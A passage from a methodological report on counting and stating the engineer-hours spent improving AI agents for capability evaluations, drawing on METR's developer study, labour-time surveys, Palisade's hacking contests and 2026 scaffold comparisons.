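False precision is a more serious objection. In an hour, an engineer might read a transcript, notice a formatting error, change the prompt and restart the run. That hour could be recorded under diagnosis, agent bugs, prompts or supervision, so an entry of "50 hours" for diagnosis is partly a guess. Different teams would also guess differently, and they won't agree on the hours spent fixing task bugs if they disagree about what counts as one. When Kirgis and colleagues compared their review of τ-Bench Airline with one by a team at Amazon, the two reviews differed on whether 9 of the 50 tasks were faulty.

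Rounding to the nearest ten hours would help a little, and using fewer categories would help more. The invented team could report 140 hours on environments, tasks and scoring, 200 on improving the agent, including diagnosis, and 60 on supervising runs, final scoring and writing. Most of the hours that are hard to classify would then fall within the 200, whichever label the engineer chose. The team would still have to decide how to classify the time it spent reading an agent's transcript when that reading showed that the task was broken.

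## Recording the hours and stating them

Once a team has decided which work to count, it has to find out how many hours that work took. It can ask the engineers at the end, which takes almost no effort and may be how METR arrived at "around 2-3 engineer weeks". Or the engineers can record their hours as they work, which takes more effort. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well people remember their working time.

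### Remembered and recorded hours

Some useful evidence comes from an experiment METR ran to find out whether AI tools made programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). The programmers completed 246 real tasks from these projects, averaging two hours each. Before starting, they forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools.

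The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. They recorded how long they worked on each task, and according to these records the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Even though they had kept these records themselves, when METR asked them after the study how AI had affected their working time, they estimated that it had saved them 20%, close to their forecast.

Suppose a piece of work takes 100 hours without AI. Based on the recorded effect, it would take 119 hours with AI, but someone who believed AI saved 20% would estimate 80. Engineers who build scaffolds also use AI tools, so they might underestimate their hours in the same way. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because METR asked about the effect of AI, not total hours. A programmer could know that she had worked 40 hours and still be wrong about how long the work would have taken without AI.

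The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) has since run a second experiment and thinks newer tools probably help more. It still warns that programmers' estimates of the benefit can be quite unreliable.

The hours in the 2025 trial were also self-reported, though the programmers reported them task by task. They also recorded their screens most of the time, so Becker and colleagues could repeat the calculation using the video lengths. This gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the self-reported hours for the same tasks. The close match suggests that the errors didn't favour one condition over the other, but the hours could still be wrong. If programmers always overstated their hours by 15%, the percentage slowdown would be the same.

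For a separate analysis of how the programmers spent their time, the researchers discarded 54 of 128 recordings because of cheating, a broken video, or a difference of more than 20% between the recording and the reported time. They don't say how many they discarded for the last reason, so it is hard to tell how inaccurate a single reported time might be.

Labour statisticians have studied total hours more directly, by comparing survey answers with time diaries. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *The overestimated workweek revisited*, found that employed people in an American and a Belgian survey estimated 5–10% more working time than their diaries showed. People who claimed long hours accounted for most of the excess.

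*Is the workweek really overestimated*, a reply in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, disputes part of this. People overstated their usual hours, but on average they correctly reported the hours they had actually worked. When the researchers recalculated the American figures in the 2011 article, the average gap for actual hours was negligible. *Measuring time at work* (Jacobs, 1998) found that self-reports agreed well with another measure of working time, but that for some workers it mattered whether the question was about last week or last year.

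An evaluator who has to rely on memory should therefore ask each engineer how many hours she worked on the model last week, not how many she usually works. Dividing those hours among several activities is harder, and the surveys didn't test it. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) attributes part of the gap between estimates and diaries to jobs made up of non-standardised tasks. Elicitation fits that description, although the later reply casts doubt on the size of the gap.

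It isn't clear whether an engineer will remember too many hours or too few. The surveys suggest that people overestimate their hours, if anything, while the trial suggests that they may underestimate the time spent on work they did with AI. A figure given from memory therefore needs a wide range in both directions.

### Five ways to obtain the figure

This section compares the methods using the invented project from the previous section, in which three engineers logged 400 hours over four weeks. The costs in the table are rough guesses.

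| Method | Cost for the project | Typical error | Usual direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate made afterwards | Under 1 hour | People forget scattered work, or repeat what they had planned | Either |
| Daily timesheet | 5 hours | Rounding, and filling in several days at once | Slightly too high |
| Calendar entries | 1 to 2 hours | Most solitary work is missing | Too low |
| Commit and run logs | 8 hours to write a script | Reading leaves no trace, while unattended runs do | Too low from commits, too high from runs |
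| Screen recording | Up to 400 hours to label everything | Work away from the screen is missing, and idle time looks like work | Too low, unless idle time stays in |

The main weakness of daily timesheets is that people don't fill them in every day. An engineer who enters five days on Friday afternoon is estimating from memory, and she will be tempted to write her contracted eight hours for each day.

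Research funders have long faced this problem because grants pay for labour. On the EU's (2024) time declaration form for its grants, a worker enters the days she worked on the project each month, in amounts as small as a quarter of a day, and lists the parts of the project she worked on. She and her supervisor sign and date each month's entry, and the employer keeps the form in case of an audit. The smallest example in an earlier version (EU, 2021) was half a day.

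That is adequate for paying salaries but too coarse for elicitation. A quarter of an eight-hour day is two hours, as long as the repair that raised a score by 12 points in this report's first example. The worker also gives a single total of days for the month, without dividing it among the parts of the project. An evaluator who copied the form would know how long someone had worked, but not whether she had spent the time on prompts or on broken tasks. The two signatures are worth copying, though, and take very little effort.

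Calendars show what people planned to do. A meeting booked for two hours may end after 40 minutes, and an afternoon spent working alone on failed runs may not appear at all. Calendars are most useful for reconstructing meetings and days off.

Programmers save changes to code as commits, each with a date and time. Suppose an engineer makes commits at 10:10, 11:40 and 16:30, and works 4.5 hours on the model that day. A script that counts from the first commit to the last gives 6.3 hours. A script that ignores any gap longer than two hours gives 1.5. It misses the early afternoon, when the engineer was reading transcripts and had nothing to save.

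Run logs, the automatic records of when each agent started and stopped, can include hours when no person was working. An agent that works through 100 tasks overnight may add ten hours to the log while everyone is asleep.

Screen recording captures the most detail, but somebody has to watch the videos. METR paid people who knew how to program to label what the developers were doing, in 27 categories and to within about ten seconds, a process Becker and colleagues call time-intensive. The labels covered 143 hours of video, or 29% of the developers' working time, and METR kept 84 of those hours for analysis.

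They also warn of two biases. The labellers worked through the shorter recordings first, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review. A team of evaluators could avoid the first bias by choosing recordings at random. Labelling one day in ten of the invented project would take about 40 hours if the labellers watched at normal speed, which is still eight times as long as the timesheets would take.

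For most evaluations, a daily timesheet is probably best, with commits and run logs as a check. Engineers already produce the commits and logs for other reasons, and they can recall an afternoon they forgot to record more easily the next morning than a month later.

### Rules for the log

Half an hour is a sensible smallest unit. Whatever the unit, the engineers should round to the nearest one rather than always up. If each of the three engineers makes six entries a day for 20 days and always rounds up to the next half-hour, the entries gain about 15 minutes each on average. Over 360 entries, this adds about 90 hours to a 400-hour project. Rounding to the nearest half-hour removes most of this error, but jobs shorter than 15 minutes are then recorded as zero. An engineer can combine several of these into one entry at the end of the day.

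Preparation can take up much of the time spent on a short task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people making 50 attempts at METR's tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect a network connection.

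An engineer who opens a task to see why an agent failed has to do some of the same reading. If she logs only the ten minutes she spent changing the prompt, she may leave out half the job. Engineers who know their own tasks probably need less preparation than the people in the recordings, who were new to theirs. Even so, a log entry should start when the engineer turns to the job, and so include any reading she does before she starts typing.

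Interruptions don't count toward engineer-hours. Becker and colleagues told their developers to record only active time, so 2.5 hours of work spread over a week would count as 2.5 hours. The few minutes an engineer needs to find her place again after a phone call do count, because she spends them on the model.

Waiting is harder to classify. In the trial, developers who could use AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output, and one said he spent such waits on Twitter. It makes no sense to stop the clock for 20 seconds or to log a six-hour run as six hours of labour. A workable rule is to count waits of up to ten minutes if the engineer stays with the job, and to leave out longer ones. An engineer who starts a long run and checks it twice, for 15 minutes each time, logs half an hour.

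If an engineer switches to a second model, the hours she spends on it count toward that model. *TurkScanner* (2019) describes a tool that times small online jobs in a similar way. When workers switched between jobs, the tool never timed two at once, because its designers assumed that nobody can multitask perfectly. Workers could then choose among four measures of their working time, including their own estimate, so even a very small job can have several defensible times. Assigning each hour to a single task becomes difficult when one person supervises several AI agents, as METR found in its second experiment.

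Meetings count for everyone who attends if they are about this model or its agent, so the weekly staff meeting does not count. Two people who spend four hours on a bug together log eight engineer-hours, even if one of them mostly watches.

Unpaid overtime counts in full. Grant accounting is a poor guide here because it limits each person's time, much as the OECD's statistics do. According to Detschew's *How to Declare Days Worked on EU Grants*, a guide on a grant-software company's website, nobody may declare more than 215 days a year across all EU projects. With eight-hour days, that is 1,720 hours, so someone who works 50 hours a week for 44 weeks would have to leave out 480 hours, or 12 engineer-weeks.

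### A sample log and statement

The entries below are invented. Two engineers and a security specialist are improving an agent for Model A and measuring their progress on 40 development tasks.

| Date | Role | Model | Activity | Hours | Tasks solved before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March | Engineer 1 | A | Read 12 failed runs and found instructions cut off | 3.5 | 12, no rerun |
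| 3 March | Engineer 1 | A | Fixed the code that cut off the instructions | 2.0 | 12, 17 |
| 4 March | Engineer 2 | A | Tried a prompt that asks for a written plan, then dropped it | 6.0 | 17, 16 |
| 5 March | Engineers 1 and 2 | A | Built a better file-editing tool together, 4 hours each | 8.0 | 17, 21 |
| 6 March | Security specialist | All | Repaired two tasks whose scoring rejected correct answers | 4.0 | 21, 23 |
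| 9 March | Engineer 2 | A and B | Wrote code that retries failed commands | 5.0 | 23, 23 |

People are most likely to leave out the entry for 4 March, because nothing in the finished agent shows that anyone did the work. The scores help readers see which changes mattered, but a difference of one task means little, because the same agent could easily solve one task more or fewer if the engineers ran it again.

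The log contains 28.5 hours. Work on the agent for Model A alone took 19.5 of them, and another 5 went into code that Model B's agent also uses. The figure for Model A is therefore between 19.5 and 24.5 hours, depending on how the shared code is counted. The engineers may also have made mistakes in their entries. Allowing for an error of 10% either way, which is a guess, widens the range to about 18 to 27 hours. The specialist's 4 hours are kept separate because they were shared work.

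A report could then include this paragraph:

> Between 2 and 9 March, two engineers spent 18 to 27 engineer-hours improving the agent for Model A. The range allows for errors in the log and for 5 hours spent on code that Model B's agent also uses. Six of the hours went into a planning prompt that did not help. A security specialist spent another 4 hours repairing two faulty tasks, which we used for all models. The agent went from solving 12 of the 40 development tasks to solving 23, and 2 of the 11 additional successes came from the repaired tasks. Staff logged their hours daily to the nearest half-hour and left out unattended runs.

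Without a log, the team could still write most of this paragraph from commits, run logs and conversations with the engineers. It would have to say that it had reconstructed the hours and give a much wider range, perhaps 15 to 40 hours. The team would be especially likely to miss the 3.5 hours of reading on 2 March.

### Inflated and understated figures

A team can make its effort look larger without inventing any hours. In the three-engineer project, it could report the 480 hours on the payroll instead of the 200 spent improving the agent. It could also count the 140 hours of shared work on environments, tasks and scoring once for each of the four models it tested, making 560. Including the hours of unattended runs would raise the total further.

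Teams can understate their hours just as easily. The three engineers spent 70 of their 200 hours on ideas they tried and dropped, and leaving these out would reduce the total to 130. Teams can also omit evenings and weekends, the time of contractors who rated training examples, or work on the scaffold from before they had access to the model.

How a team is tempted to misstate its hours depends on what it wants readers to believe. Testers who report that a model lacks a dangerous ability look more convincing if they worked for a long time. A company that announces a high score may prefer to report few hours, because the model looks better if the result took little work. If the company compares its model with a competitor's, it has a reason to understate the effort spent on its own and overstate the effort spent on the other. Many errors are probably innocent, though, because an engineer who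 reconstructs a month's hours from memory has to guess.

Outsiders can check a log more easily if each entry includes the identifiers of the related commits and runs. They could pick 20 entries at random and ask to see the matching records. The 3 March entry in the sample log should match a commit that fixes the cut-off instructions and a later run in which the agent solves 17 tasks. The prompt abandoned on 4 March should appear in the run log even if the engineer never saved it as part of the agent. Reading transcripts leaves the least evidence, unless the program that displays them records who opened them and when.

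Keeping the log in a system that stores every version with its date also lets outsiders see whether the engineers entered their hours on the day they worked them or filled in the whole month just before publication.

These records can show that somebody did the work, but not that it took six hours rather than four. Personnel records can reveal some errors in the hours. Something is wrong if an engineer logged seven hours on a day when she was on leave, or if her entries for several projects add up to more than she could have worked. A total above the 480 hours on the payroll would also need an explanation, such as overtime.

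Screen recordings would be stronger evidence of the hours, but few engineers would want strangers to watch them work. METR promised its developers that it wouldn't share their videos outside the organisation. Run logs can also be sensitive, since a transcript from a test of dangerous abilities may contain instructions that nobody should publish. The team could give outsiders only the times, identifiers and scores, and let an auditor under a confidentiality agreement read the rest.

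## Why equal hours give unequal results

Even an accurate log records only how long people worked. How much the agent improved in that time depends on who did the work, what they started with and which model they used. Two hacking contests from March 2025 allow a rare comparison because several teams entered agents in the same challenges and two of those teams reported their hours.

### Two hacking contests

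Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the AI side of both contests. Hack The Box, a company that sets hacking challenges, supplied the tasks. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results. Both were "capture the flag" contests, in which each challenge contains a hidden string of text that contestants find by exploiting a weakness in a program, a cipher or a website.

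In the first contest, teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges. Seven AI agents took part, and four of them solved 19 each. The team behind one of the four, CAI, had spent about 500 dev-hours on its scaffold, while the participant behind another, Imperturbable, had spent 17. A third was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, and Palisade had done little more than prompt it to solve hacking challenges.

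A week later, CAI and three of Palisade's agents entered a harder contest with 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 of them and Claude Code solved 5.

| Agent | Reported work | First contest (20) | Second contest (62) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAI | About 500 dev-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Ready-made agent with a prompt, no hours given | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | None given | 19 | Did not enter |
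| Imperturbable | 17 dev-hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | None given | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | None given | 14 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's React&Plan | No hours given | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade's Aider | None given | Did not enter | 3 |

The evidence is too thin to show how much CAI's developers gained from their more than 480 hours of work. From the first contest alone, a reader might conclude that the hours were wasted, and from the second alone, that they quadrupled the score.

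The first contest was too easy to separate the best agents. Palisade had tried to choose challenges so that its own React&Plan agent would solve about half, but that agent solved 14 of the 20. Four agents solved 19, so a better one could have gained only one more point. The organisers ranked tied teams by speed, and CAI came 20th while Imperturbable came 33rd, so the extra work on CAI may have made it faster. But Claude Code came 21st.

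The figures of 17 and 500 hours also measure different things. Imperturbable's developer started from Claude Code and EnIGMA, a hacking agent that academic researchers had already built, and spent much of the time on prompts that discouraged the model from guessing the flag, told it to inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools that were easier for it to use. The 17 hours therefore exclude all the work that Anthropic and the EnIGMA researchers had done. CAI's developers built their own scaffold, which they describe in their paper's title as ready for "bug bounties", the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who find security flaws. Some of the 500 hours probably went into features that didn't help in this contest.

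Both teams reported their own hours, and Petrov and Volkov don't say how either team counted them or which language model CAI used. The entrants were also self-selected. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, but none accepted, and CAI's team got in touch without a targeted invitation. Only two teams ran agents in the second contest, so the comparison between 500 hours and a ready-made agent is based on one team of each kind.

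Petrov and Volkov blame that pair's unequal scores on Palisade's setup, which they had not designed to interact with external machines. About two-thirds of the challenges required this. Claude Code could have attempted the other 21 or so normally, but it solved at most a quarter of them, so the missing connection can't be the whole explanation. Still, an engineer might have added the connection in a day or two. Nobody tested how much of the 15-challenge gap between the two agents depended on it rather than on the rest of CAI's 500 hours.

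### Skill and familiarity

Software engineers have argued for decades about how much programmers differ. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, compared programmers who debugged at a terminal with others who handed in their jobs and waited for the results. The researchers considered the "striking individual differences" between programmers perhaps the most important practical finding. The experiment became famous for a ratio of 28:1, because the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug a program and the fastest took 6.

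Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, explains why the 28:1 ratio is wrong. It mixes people who worked at a terminal with people who had to wait two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14:1. Three of the twelve programmers also wrote in assembly language instead of the high-level language the researchers recommended. Without those three, the ratio falls to 9.5:1. Another researcher had published these corrections in 1981, but people kept quoting the original figure.

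Prechelt's main objection is that comparing the slowest person with the fastest gives a larger ratio when more people take part, since somebody will always take a little longer. He collected working times from experiments with 614 people on 61 tasks and compared a typical member of the slower half of each group with a typical member of the faster half. The usual ratio was about 2:1. Even between the slowest and fastest quarters it was typically only 2 or 3 to 1, although tasks that involved writing a whole program varied more. The choice of measure made a large difference in *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), where Java programmers all solved the same problem. The slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the ratio between the upper and lower quartiles was about 2.6.

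Most of the people in Prechelt's data were students, and he warns that working programmers may differ more from one another because their training is more varied. But he also cites a study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations that found a ratio of 1.9 between the slower and faster halves.

These experiments measured how long people took to finish a task, whereas elicitation has no natural end. Prechelt noticed that working times varied least when people reviewed someone else's work for mistakes. Reviewers can stop at almost any moment, so he suggests that differences in ability affected the quality of the reviews more than the time they took. Likewise, if two engineers both stop eliciting after 100 hours because the access window has closed, the difference in their skill appears entirely in the agent's score.

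Familiarity can matter more than general skill. Kwa and colleagues had maintainers of one of METR's code repositories and experienced contractors who had never seen the code fix the same faults. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. But METR has times for both groups on only four faults, and for one of them the contractor worked on a slightly different version. Across all four, the maintainers spent 35 minutes and the contractors 356, about ten times as long. Two of the contractors' solutions also scored lower, including one that needed changes before METR could use it.

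The contractors often did not know the particular tools and methods used in the code. An engineer who takes over someone else's scaffold has the same disadvantage, and may spend much of the first week learning what a maintainer already knows.

The advantage was smaller when people judged solutions instead of writing them. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a solution, and contractors took 8. But the maintainers agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 88–91% between their scores, compared with 50–60% for the contractors. Reading an agent's failed runs requires similar judgement. If two newcomers disagree about why an agent failed, at least one of them may spend the next day fixing something that didn't cause the failure.

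### Team size

In person-time, one engineer working for 12 weeks counts the same as six engineers working for two weeks. Frederick Brooks attacked this way of counting in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects. He wrote that managers who estimate in man-months confuse effort with progress and wrongly assume that people and months are interchangeable.

Some elicitation work divides easily. Six people can read 60 failed runs in about a sixth of the time one person needs. Other work has to happen in order. If a full test runs overnight, a single engineer can see the results of up to 60 rounds of changes in 12 five-day weeks. A team of six uses up the same hours in two weeks and sees only ten rounds, though it can try several ideas in each. If a bug is cutting off the end of every prompt, it may ruin every test on the first night, which might be six ideas for the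 team but only one for the single engineer.

Larger teams also have to spend more time keeping their members informed. A team of three has three pairs of people who may need to talk, and a team of six has 15.

One engineer can overlook the same mistake for 12 weeks. Petrov and Volkov therefore recommend offering prizes to outside teams, whose assumptions differ from the evaluator's. They point out that their first contest cost only $7,500 in prize money and that the best agents far exceeded their expectations.

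The labour was worth more than the prize money. CAI and Imperturbable alone reported 517 hours, so even if those two teams had won all the money, they would have earned less than $15 an hour. The organisers paid little because the contestants did most of the work at their own expense. An evaluator who counted only the organisers' hours would greatly understate the effort behind the result.

### Starting point, task and access

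Two projects from 2024 show that similar work can produce different results. In the study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents described earlier, METR used 195 tasks and began with the GPT-4 base model in a simple scaffold, which completed 5% of them. The version that OpenAI had trained further completed 30% in the same scaffold, a gain that METR reported as 26 percentage points, presumably calculated before rounding. With its most complex scaffold, METR then reached 38%. This 8-point gain was not statistically significant, so some or all of it may have been due to chance.

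*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking challenges at about high-school level. The benchmark's creators had reported a score of 40%. Palisade reached 95%, or 92% using only OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Petrov and Volkov later said the work took five weeks.

Engineering accounts for only part of the rise from 40% to 92%. The original score came from GPT-4, according to Turtayev and colleagues, although Petrov and Volkov attribute it to GPT-4o. That score covered 100 tasks, but Palisade removed 15 that its agent had no fair chance of solving, mostly because they needed web pages that no longer existed. Palisade's best agents also had five attempts at each task.

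Palisade's own tests allow a better comparison. With the original agent design, GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. The improved agent solved 79 in five attempts. Extra attempts, which take almost no human labour, explain 17 of the 53 additional tasks solved. The other 36, or about 42 percentage points, came from changes to the agent.

Some of the 79 may also reflect memorization. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those seemed easy enough to answer directly, but Turtayev and colleagues suspect OpenAI's training data included part of the benchmark. They still believe the improvement was genuine.

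Even 42 points is far more than METR's 8, probably in large part because Palisade started with a weaker agent. Its agent could take only ten actions, remembered only the last five and saw at most 500 characters of each result. An agent that limited fails tasks the model could easily solve. METR started with a simple agent that, with the same model, did noticeably better than two publicly available ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, a basic scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR also gave its agents so many tokens that their scores stopped rising before the tokens ran out.

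The tasks differed too. Palisade's were simple enough that its agent often needed only one or two steps once it could reason before acting. METR's tasks mixed programming, research and question answering, so no single fix to the agent was likely to help with all of them.

Palisade undid individual changes to its best agent, which solved 81 tasks, to measure their effects. The agent solved 78 without the planning step, 78 without the added software packages, and 77 with 10 steps instead of 30. The largest loss from any change to the scaffold came from removing "structured output", an OpenAI feature that makes the model reply in a fixed format, which reduced the total to 73. The benchmark's creators could not have used GPT-4o's version of that feature in 2023, however many hours they worked, so some of what Palisade gained per hour of work came from starting after OpenAI had built it.

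Access also limits what an hour can achieve. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and thought that full access to the model might give substantially better results. An engineer inside OpenAI could have tried methods that were unavailable to METR however many hours it spent. OpenAI's further training gained about three times as many points as METR's later work, but neither organisation published its hours, so OpenAI's gain may have taken far more labour.

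Palisade's five weeks are calendar time. The paper credits one person, Turtayev, with designing and carrying out the experiments. If he worked on them full-time, the five weeks would come to 200 engineer-hours, plus whatever his colleagues contributed. Some of this time went into building an agent that explored several lines of attack in parallel. The team hoped it would solve the last few tasks, but it did no better than the simpler design.

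The work also transferred poorly to other challenges. The React&Plan agent in the 2025 contests used the design that had reached 95% on InterCode-CTF. It solved 14 challenges in the first contest and 2 in the second, fewer than the ready-made Claude Code both times. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of this, but reporting only the weeks spent on React&Plan would have given a misleading impression of how well Palisade could test hacking ability in 2025.

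### Scaffolds and models in 2026

The models in those projects are now old. Current models may need less help using tools or following a plan, which could make it harder to gain 42 points by repairing an agent. Comparisons from 2026 suggest that the choice of scaffold still matters a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others.

In February 2026, METR tested whether it was underestimating models by using its own general-purpose scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, which they had optimised for their own models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

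Neither company's product gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR recalculated the results many times with randomly resampled data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly chance, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its estimated time horizon.

The companies' engineers spent their time building products mainly for programmers who check on the work and answer questions, whereas METR's tasks have no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted it. METR also says that its adaptations of both products were still rough, and that small changes might improve them moderately.

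*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code, yet its reported scores on a software-repair benchmark are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the developers reported their own scores, at different times and with different models. Most of the additional code in the larger systems handles safety, error recovery, costs and add-ons. Engineers may have good reasons to build such features, but they can spend months on them without raising a benchmark score.

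*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found much larger differences. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the harder tasks with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The same change of scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance.

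The study's most striking result, the 28 points, may come partly from the tools and not from the division of labour. Its ReAct agent had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds shared a search tool and an editor. Opus did not clearly do better in one of these two than in the other. The cause matters to an engineer deciding what to work on, because replacing a tool could take an afternoon, while designing a system of cooperating roles could take weeks.

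The results also conflict with METR's preliminary measurements, which suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which also generates plans and rates possible actions. On GAIA, the newer Opus benefited from planning and rating, while the newer GPT model did not. Both results could be right, because the planner-actor-rater scaffold differs from Triframe and the tasks differ too. But an engineer who used METR's tests to choose a scaffold for each company's models might have started with the wrong one.

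Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results for 18 models on several benchmarks, often with more than one scaffold. On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one raised some models' scores and lowered others. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, a specialised scaffold helped every model they compared. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

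They compared most scaffolds with a single general-purpose one, so a better baseline would have made the gains look smaller. Developers may also have fitted the specialised scaffolds too closely to their benchmarks. Even so, the leaderboard shows that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce scientific findings, whereas Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no measurable advantage on METR's tasks. An evaluator who spent a day setting up Claude Code could therefore see a large improvement on one benchmark and no measurable improvement on another.

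### A curve for diminishing returns

A simple formula helps to separate the causes. It is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data:

S(h) = S₀ + (Smax − S₀)(1 − e^(−rh))

S(h) is the agent's score after *h* hours of elicitation. S₀ is the score before elicitation starts, and Smax is the limit the engineer would approach with unlimited time, using the model, tools and access available. The rate *r* is roughly the fraction of the remaining gap to Smax that the engineer closes each hour, so early hours raise the score more than late ones.

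Skill and familiarity mainly change *r*. A better starting agent raises S₀, and a stronger model or fuller access can raise Smax. Palisade's project is consistent with a low S₀ and a high Smax, a combination that leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Suppose three engineers each work for 100 hours, the midpoint of METR's two to three engineer-weeks. Each starts with an agent that scores 0.30. Anna and Ben work on models that could reach 0.60, but Anna knows the scaffold well and makes progress four times as fast as Ben. Clara is as fast as Anna, but her model can reach only 0.36.

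| Engineer | *r* | Smax | Score after 60 hours | Score after 100 hours | Gain in the last 40 hours | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 5 points | 4 points |
| Ben | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 4 points | 18 points |
| Clara | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 1 point | 1 point |

Ben would need 400 hours to reach the score Anna reached in 100. A fourfold difference in speed is larger than the usual gap between the halves of Prechelt's groups, but an engineer who is twice as skilled and knows the code could easily be that much faster. If Anna were only twice as fast, Ben would have reached 0.49 after 100 hours, 7 points behind her.

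Evaluators often stop when further work seems to bring little improvement. By that rule, Anna and Ben have almost equal reason to stop, since Anna gained 5 points in her last 40 hours and Ben gained 4. But Anna has nearly reached her model's limit, while Ben is 18 points below his. Slow progress may mean that little is left to find or that the engineer is slow to find it.

The final scores can also mislead. Clara's 0.35 is almost all that her model can do, while Ben's higher score badly understates what his model can do. A reader might still worry more about how much ability Clara had missed, because her model's score is lower.

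Earlier scores would help to distinguish Anna from Ben. In the 40 hours before the last 40, Anna gained 11 points and Ben gained 5. Anna's gain more than halved in the last 40 hours, which suggests that she is running out of improvements, while Ben's fell by only about a fifth. If the curve were exactly right, an evaluator could calculate the remaining gap from two such gains as *g* × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), where *g* is the latest gain and *q* is its ratio to the previous one. The unrounded figures give about 4 points for Anna and 18 for Ben.

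In practice this calculation would be fragile. On a test of 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by 5 points, as much as Anna or Ben gained in 40 hours. Small errors in *q* also change the result a lot when progress is steady. If Ben's latest gain had been measured as 4.5 points instead of 4, the formula would put his remaining gap at about 48 points, more than his model could gain.

Real progress also comes in jumps. In the first example in this report, a two-hour repair added 12 points, and an engineer who had stopped the day before would have seen a flat curve. The limit can also move, for instance when a developer releases a feature such as structured output or lets the evaluator fine-tune. Palisade's attempt at a more elaborate agent failed when only four tasks remained unsolved, so its flat curve was probably close to a real limit. In its 2024 study, METR made much more than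 a token effort and gained only 8 points, an uncertain estimate, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

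## Engineer-hours when AI agents do part of the work

In every example so far, people did the elicitation themselves. An engineer in 2026 can hand much of it to coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex, and the hours she logs then cover only her own work.

### The same day's work with and without agents

Suppose an agent fails 60 of its 100 development tasks. In 2024, an engineer might spend the morning reading 12 of the failed runs and conclude that the agent gives up too early. She rewrites the prompt in the afternoon and starts a rerun before going home, having tried one change in eight logged hours.

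In 2026, she could spend half an hour writing instructions for a coding agent. The agent reads all 60 failed runs and suggests 12 changes to the prompt and scaffold. She takes another half-hour to cross out five, because two would give away the answers to particular tasks and three repeat ideas that failed last week. The agent makes the other seven changes overnight, one at a time, and reruns the tasks after each. The next morning she spends an hour reading the new code and the scores, which brings her logged time to two hours for the seven changes tried.

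In these invented figures, she tries 28 times as many changes per hour. She may not improve the agent 28 times as fast, since the one idea she had after a morning's reading may be better than all the other seven. Her two hours were also a different kind of work from the eight in 2024, because she spent them giving instructions and checking results. Anthropic has seen a similar shift among Claude Code users, where the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months.

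### Agents that improve scaffolds

Several research groups have automated this loop. They usually call the scaffold a "harness". In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a coding agent reads the runs and the scaffold's code, works out what went wrong and edits the scaffold, for example by adding a tool. It can read summaries of earlier attempts, so that it doesn't keep trying a fix that failed. A new version joins the pool of candidates if it beats the earlier ones on a separate set of tasks.

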